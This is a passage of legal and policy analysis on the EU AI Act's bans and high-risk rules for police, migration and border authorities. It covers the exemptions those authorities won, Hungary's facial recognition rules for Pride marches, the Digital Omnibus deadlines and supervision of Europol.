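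Parliament and the Council were similarly divided over crime prediction. Parliament wanted to ban software that predicts offences by profiling individuals or groups, including from their location or past crimes. Spain's ambassador called predictive policing "an important tool" in Coreper in October 2023, and Ireland, the Czech Republic and Finland argued against a complete ban a month later. The Council's trilogue text would have banned only opening a criminal investigation into someone solely because of a prediction, without reasonable suspicion or a meaningful human assessment.

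The final ban applies to any assessment of the risk that a person will commit a crime, if it rests solely on profiling or personality traits. The recitals give nationality, debt and type of car as examples of such characteristics. Maggiore and colleagues say that the Act allows predictive policing as long as humans oversee it, but the exception for software that supports a human assessment is narrower, because that assessment must already rest on objective, verifiable facts directly linked to a criminal activity. The word "solely" means that the ban may not cover systems that combine a profile with other evidence, and it generally does not cover predictions about places rather than people.

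Parliament voted to ban emotion recognition, which tries to infer feelings or intentions from such things as faces and voices, in law enforcement, border management, workplaces and education. The Council accepted the ban only for workplaces and education, with an exception for medical or safety reasons, and the final Act follows the Council's wording almost exactly. Amnesty International's *EU AI Act Trilogues* called this limitation "bizarre", on the grounds that the technology violates human dignity wherever it is used. The recitals support at least part of this criticism, because they cite serious doubts about the scientific basis of these systems but then ban them only at work and in education. Press reports that police and border authorities may use emotion recognition are therefore correct for suspects and travellers, but the workplace ban still applies when a police force monitors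 the moods of its own officers.

Biometric categorisation means sorting people by their bodily data, for instance to infer their religion or politics from their faces. Parliament wanted to ban it for sensitive characteristics. France told the Council in November 2023 that police should still be able to search for someone who displayed a belief, for example with a badge, if that person was involved in violent extremism or posed a terrorist risk. The Council's trilogue text accordingly allowed categorisation where the characteristic had a direct link to a specific crime or threat. Parliament kept that exception out of the final Act. The ban probably does not cover software that searches for badges, as in France's example, because a badge is not biometric data.

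However, Article 5(1)(g) excludes the labelling or filtering of lawfully acquired biometric data "or categorizing of biometric data in the area of law enforcement". Maggiore and colleagues conclude that police are free to use the banned systems on anyone. The quoted words could support them if read in isolation, but a court would probably prefer a narrower reading, because theirs would exempt police from the ban almost entirely and recital 30 describes much more modest uses, such as sorting images by hair or eye colour.

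Special protocols to the EU treaties generally exempt the police in Ireland and Denmark from the rules on identifying people live or from recordings, and from the bans on crime prediction and biometric categorisation.

### Hungary and the first test of the ban

It is uncertain how many member states have passed laws under Article 5(5) since the bans took effect. The main public dispute has been about Hungary, where parliament changed the rules on assemblies, petty offences and facial recognition in March 2025. The changes allowed the police to ban Pride marches and punish participants. Biometric Update's *Hungary law permitting live facial recognition at outlawed Pride event challenged* reported fines of up to 500 euros for participants and up to a year in prison for organisers. Police could also use automated facial recognition for any petty offence.

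Brando Benifei, one of Parliament's two lead negotiators on the Act, told Euronews (2025) that the plan was illegal because police may not use biometric cameras on peaceful protesters without a link to serious crime. The campaign group AlgorithmWatch also argued that the Act makes no exception for prosecuting petty offences. Both are right about live identification, because taking part in a banned march is not among the 16 offences and does not carry a four-year sentence.

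But the Hungarian rules do not require live identification. Biometric Update's *Hungary called out for plan to use facial recognition for LGBTQ surveillance* reports a Commission spokesperson as saying that how the AI Act applies would depend on whether the police used facial recognition live or retrospectively. If officers photograph a march and search a database days later, Article 5(1)(h) does not apply, and Article 26(10) does not yet bind them. Opponents would have to rely on the Charter of Fundamental Rights and the Law Enforcement Directive, which allows the police to process biometric data only where strictly necessary. Once Article 26(10) applies, a court may have to decide whether a Hungarian petty offence counts as a criminal offence.

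The Commission criticised the law early on. Its spokesperson Thomas Regnier said it would not hesitate to act, according to heise online's *Pride parades*. In September 2025, before a Pride march in the city of Pécs, three organisations asked the Commission to open infringement proceedings under the AI Act (ECNL's *Civil society urges the European Commission to uphold the AI Act* (2025)). It appears not to have opened any by late 2026.

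In April 2026 the CJEU found that the provision of Hungary's child protection law used as the basis for the assembly ban breached EU law. Czene (2026), in *A rendőrség feltehetőleg a kormányváltás miatt nem tiltotta meg a Budapest Pride-ot*, reported that after a change of government the police did not prohibit the Budapest march in June, although the ban was still law. The 2025 facial recognition rules were also still in force that month.

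In October, the Hungarian parliament voted to remove anti-LGBTQ+ provisions from the earlier legislation (Euronews' *Hungarian lawmakers vote to cut anti-LGBTQ+ legislation from Orbán-era law* (2026)). This would not by itself narrow the facial recognition rules, which are in a separate law and apply to every petty offence. In June, six civil society groups had asked the government to restore that law to its earlier form and then consult the public on how serious an offence should be before police may use facial recognition, according to HVG's *Civil szervezetek kérik a kormánytól és a parlamenttől a Pride megtartását ellehetetlenítő* (2026).

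## Lighter duties for high-risk police and migration systems

Article 5 bans only a few of the tools that police and migration authorities use, and the Act classes many of the others as high-risk. The European Commission's *Law Enforcement* explains that police tools are included because the authorities have far more power than the people they deal with, and their actions can lead to surveillance, arrest or loss of liberty. On migration, the Commission points out that the people affected are often vulnerable and depend on the authority's decision. The governments accepted that these systems are high-risk but negotiated exemptions for the authorities that use them, mostly from duties to inform outsiders.

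### What is on the list

Annex III of the Act lists the high-risk uses. Point 6 covers five uses in law enforcement:

- estimating the risk that someone will become a victim of crime
- polygraphs and similar tools
- judging the reliability of evidence
- estimating the risk that someone will offend, if the estimate does not rest solely on profiling
- profiling people in the course of an investigation

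One of the European Commission's examples is software that combines police reports, restraining orders and social services records to estimate how much danger someone faces from domestic violence. If the software underestimates the danger, the victim may not get protection.

Point 7 covers four uses in migration, asylum and border control: polygraphs again, and systems that assess the risk a traveller or migrant poses, help officials examine applications for asylum, visas or residence permits, or detect or identify people. Facial recognition and other biometric systems come under point 1.

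A provider can declare that a listed system is not high-risk, for instance because it performs only a narrow procedural task. Providers cannot do this for systems that profile people, which include most software that scores individuals. The Commission had to publish guidelines on the classification by February 2026, but was still consulting on a draft in May (the European Commission's *Draft Commission guidelines on the classification of high-risk AI systems* (2026)).

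The list of high-risk uses changed during the negotiations. The Commission's proposal included police software for detecting deepfakes and for "crime analytics", which searches large, unrelated data sets for hidden patterns and connections. The Council removed both in its general approach, and neither returned, although Parliament had wanted to keep crime analytics. The Council also removed software that checks whether travel documents are genuine, which Parliament wanted to keep. Parliament added two uses: identifying people in border management and forecasting migration movements. The final Act includes only the first, and expressly leaves out the verification of travel documents.

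Removing crime analytics may have changed less than it seems. The German federal government and states are now writing rules for automated data analysis, and Pfeffer (2026) concludes in *Die neue DNA des Polizeirechts* that such tools regularly qualify as high-risk AI. The entry on profiling probably covers many of them, because software that links a suspect's contacts, vehicles and earlier police records evaluates that person. A tool that looks for patterns in anonymous crime statistics would be outside the list.

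In a July 2023 statement published by Access Now, campaigners called for bans on migration risk assessments and profiles of individuals based on personal and sensitive data, and on predictive analytics used to stop or curtail migration. The Act instead classes risk assessment as a high-risk use. It neither bans forecasts of migration movements nor lists them as high-risk, so an authority can use one to decide where to send patrol boats without any high-risk duties, provided the forecast predicts routes and numbers and not the behaviour of individuals.

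*Automating Authority*, an April 2025 report by the civil liberties group Statewatch, describes the Protect Not Surveil coalition's failed attempt to
extend the ban on predicting crime from profiles to migration, asylum and border control. The European Data Protection Supervisor (EDPS), which oversees the EU's own institutions, was also unconvinced by the ban's omission of administrative offences. The omission could matter for migrants wherever national law treats irregular entry or stay as an administrative offence.

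### The exemptions

**Registration.** Providers normally have to enter a high-risk system in a public EU database before they sell it, and public authorities have to register that they use it. For police, migration, asylum and border systems, both entries go into a secure section that only the Commission and the national supervisory authorities can open, according to the European Commission's *Article 49*. (Statewatch adds the EDPS, which would make sense for EU agencies, but Article 49 does not mention it.)

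The non-public entries are also shorter. They name the provider, the system, its purpose and the authority using it, but omit the description of its data and operating logic, the instructions for use and the summary of the authority's fundamental rights assessment. If a provider has declared a system not to be high-risk, the entry also omits the condition the provider relied on. The Council's general approach had exempted these systems from registration, so the non-public section was a compromise. The Council said it needed special rules for police to keep sensitive operational data confidential.

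At least two competent people must separately confirm a match from a remote biometric identification system before anyone acts on it, according to the European Commission's *Article 14*. Police, border, migration and asylum authorities are exempt where EU or national law treats this check as disproportionate. Recital 73, reproduced by the law firm Mishcon de Reya, justifies the check by the serious consequences of a wrong match, but adds that it should not cause "unnecessary burden". The exemption requires a law, so a police chief cannot simply declare the check disproportionate. But the Act does not define "disproportionate", and the authorities eligible for the exemption are the main users of this technology. A human must still oversee the system when the exemption applies.

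A provider normally has to assess whether a system conforms to the Act before anyone uses it. Under Article 46, a supervisory authority can allow any user to start before this assessment is complete for exceptional reasons such as public security or the protection of life. In an emergency, police and civil protection authorities can start without permission if they request it during or after use "without undue delay". If the supervisor refuses, they must stop immediately and discard the results. The supervisor can approve the use only if it concludes that the system meets the Act's requirements. Live facial recognition still needs its own separate authorisation.

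Statewatch doubts that any existing AI system could deal with such an emergency, and expects police to use the exemption simply because it is available. The doubt seems too strong, since software that searches hours of video for an attacker's car could plausibly help. The concern about police use is harder to dismiss, because the Act sets no deadline in hours for the request, although it sets one for live facial recognition.

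**Sensitive operational data.** Users of high-risk systems have to report serious incidents and risks, and supervisors exchange information with each other and with the Commission. Police can leave out "sensitive operational data", which the Act defines as data about preventing, investigating or prosecuting crime whose disclosure could jeopardise criminal proceedings. Statewatch objects that the Act does not define "operational data" or say who decides what is sensitive. Under the Act's definition, a suspect's name would often qualify, but the error rate of a program used in hundreds of cases normally would not. However, the police first decide what to withhold, and a supervisor may not know what they have left out.

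Article 50 requires providers to ensure people know when they are dealing with an AI system, and to mark artificially generated content. Users must tell people when they are subject to emotion recognition or biometric categorisation. These duties do not apply where the law authorises a system for detecting, preventing or investigating crime, although a chatbot through which the public reports crimes must still identify itself. An undercover officer, for example, could hardly use a profile labelled as AI-generated. The exemption does not cover migration, so an asylum office that used emotion recognition to assess an applicant's story would have to tell the applicant.

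Users of high-risk systems must also tell people when a system helps make decisions about them. For police work, the Law Enforcement Directive applies instead, and it lets member states legislate to delay, restrict or withhold this information to protect an investigation.

A similar exemption applies to testing a high-risk system in real conditions before it goes on sale. Participants must normally consent, but police can test a system without consent if asking for it would make the test impossible. In that case, the test must have no negative effect on the participants, and the tester must delete their data afterwards.

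### Who supervises these authorities

Article 74(8) requires member states to give this task to their data protection authorities, or to other bodies that meet the same conditions of independence. The EDPS supervises EU agencies such as Europol and Frontex. These supervisors know police databases well, but 80 per cent of national authorities had too little money for their existing work, according to a 2021 European Data Protection Board study cited by Statewatch.

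Police and migration authorities have some control over access to their technical documentation, but not as much as Statewatch says. If an authority has developed a system itself, the documents stay on its premises and only staff with security clearance may see them, but the supervisor is entitled to immediate access or a copy. Supervisors must also consult the authority before sharing certain information with other countries, but they do not need its consent.

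Statewatch also complains that most police and migration systems undergo no external conformity assessment. That is correct, but providers of high-risk software for schools, employers and banks also assess their own systems, so this is not a privilege for security authorities.

The Digital Omnibus on AI, which the European Union adopted in July 2026, divides the supervision of some systems. If a company builds a system on its own general-purpose AI model and sells it to the police, the Commission's AI Office will supervise the company, while the national authority continues to supervise the police. The Omnibus also requires equality bodies and other authorities that protect fundamental rights to request a system's documents through the supervisor, which now has to obtain them from the provider or user where necessary. These bodies can still ask the user directly where other laws allow it.

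### One visa application

Suppose a French consulate in Dakar introduces software in 2028 that estimates how likely a visa applicant is to stay in Europe illegally. The software is high-risk under point 7, and because it profiles people, the provider cannot declare that it isn't. The provider must manage risks, check the quality of the data, document the system and assess its conformity. The French authorities must assess its effects on fundamental rights, assign trained staff to oversee it and keep its logs. Both must register, but in the non-public section of the EU database.

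A journalist or a migrants' group searching the EU database would therefore find nothing about the software. The French supervisor could see the entry and demand the full documentation, and an equality body could ask the supervisor for it.

The applicant's rights depend partly on where they are. Article 86 gives people a right to an explanation of a high-risk system's role in a decision that significantly affects them. But the Act covers only affected persons "located in the Union", so an applicant in Dakar probably cannot use this right, while someone renewing a residence permit in Lyon can. Statewatch concludes that visa applicants abroad enjoy none of the protections the Act offers to individuals in the EU. This is largely correct for individual rights, but the duties on data quality and human oversight bind the provider and the French authorities wherever the applicant lives. The duty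 to tell the applicant about the software probably applies too, because it falls on the user and the exemption for police work does not cover an ordinary visa decision.

Other laws give visa applicants some protection. Applicants can request their personal data under the GDPR, and EU visa law requires the consulate to give reasons for a refusal and allows an appeal. If the refusal cited only a risk score, the applicant could also challenge it under the CJEU's judgment on airline passenger data, because they could not tell why the program had produced that score.

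### Later dates for systems already in use

The example assumes new software. The Act gives public authorities more time for older systems, and still more for the EU's large databases.

| System | Date in the original Act | Date after the Omnibus |
|---|---|---|
| New high-risk systems under Annex III | 2 August 2026 | 2 December 2027 |
| Existing systems intended for public authorities | 2 August 2030, if on the market or in service before 2 August 2026 | 2 August 2030, if on the market or in service before 2 December 2027 |
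| AI components of the databases in Annex X, if on the market or in service before 2 August 2027 | 31 December 2030 | Unchanged |

The European Union delayed the rules for new systems because, it said, technical standards and national supervisors were late. It kept the 2030 deadline for public authorities, but more systems can now qualify for it, because a tool that goes on the market in November 2027 counts as existing. The recitals also apply the grace period to every unit of the same type and model. A police force could therefore buy software in 2029 that another force had first used in 2027, and have until August 2030 to comply, as long as nobody had significantly changed the design.

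Annex X lists the laws governing the EU's main migration and police databases. These databases include the Schengen Information System, through which police and border guards share alerts; the Visa Information System; the asylum fingerprint database Eurodac; the Entry/Exit System for border crossings; and ETIAS, which screens travellers who do not need a visa. The Visa Information System and ETIAS will use algorithms to profile applicants for security, illegal immigration and epidemic risks. If the assessment in Dakar ran inside the Visa Information System and was in service before August 2027, the high-risk duties would not apply to it until the end of 2030.

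This exemption is partial and lasts until the end of 2030, although Statewatch calls it a "total exemption from the law until 2030". The bans in Article 5 still apply, as artificialintelligenceact.eu's *Article 111* shows. The EU must also take the Act's requirements into account when it evaluates these databases or amends the laws behind them. The delay covers only AI components that are ready in time, not everything later added to a database.

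These qualifications give travellers little protection before 2031. The ban on crime prediction does not cover predicting the risk of illegal immigration, and a duty to take requirements into account is much weaker than a duty to meet them. Statewatch's description is therefore largely accurate for profiling in visa and travel applications. Other existing systems become subject to the duties earlier if their design changes significantly, but Article 111(1) contains no such rule.

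Under the Omnibus, a database component that enters service between August and December 2027 misses the cut-off for Annex X but appears to qualify as an ordinary existing system. It would have to comply by August 2030, almost five months before an older component of the same database.

### Secrecy, paperwork and outside scrutiny

Police defend the exemptions mainly by arguing that criminals can avoid tools they know a force has, and that every report or second check takes time officers could spend on a case. Senior officers pressed these concerns on governments through the European Clearing Board, an informal police group linked to Europol. A Europol document that Statewatch obtained credits the group with "important changes in the Council position", including on the publication of police AI systems. Lobbyists have reason to exaggerate their success, but the Council did adopt the registration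 exemption that the document mentions.

Statewatch accepts that details of particular investigations may need to stay secret, but argues that the public should know what methods the police have so that it can debate them. For the register, this is the stronger argument, because an entry describes a product and its purpose rather than a case, and the rules on sensitive operational data already protect cases. Secrecy is easier to defend for a covert surveillance tool than for software that scores visa applications, yet Article 49 treats them alike. Journalists, researchers and defence lawyers can still use freedom of information requests and court proceedings, but they first have to suspect that a system exists.

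Confidential supervision can also miss systems. In May 2026, former Europol officials told journalists that the agency had for years run "shadow systems" outside its main IT environment, avoiding data protection requirements. A public register might not have revealed them either, since an agency that hides a system from its supervisor is unlikely to register it.

The argument about paperwork reappears in the Commission's proposal for a new Europol regulation, published on 24 June 2026. According to Statewatch's *New Europol proposal pushes for deregulation and more AI in policing* (2026), the proposal describes procedural safeguards as "administrative burdens". Europol may now store data only on certain categories of people, such as suspects and victims, and only in connection with existing investigations. The proposal would let it collect data on people with no link to an investigation and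 then decide whether the data are relevant. The Commission wants to make Europol the EU's leader in AI-driven policing, and says that less manual handling of data would free national police for their core work.

Until the AI Act's high-risk duties apply, data protection law is the main check on how Europol uses AI, and the proposal would relax that law. Europol's own analysis systems are not in Annex X, but any that enter service before December 2027 would probably have until August 2030 to meet the AI Act's requirements.
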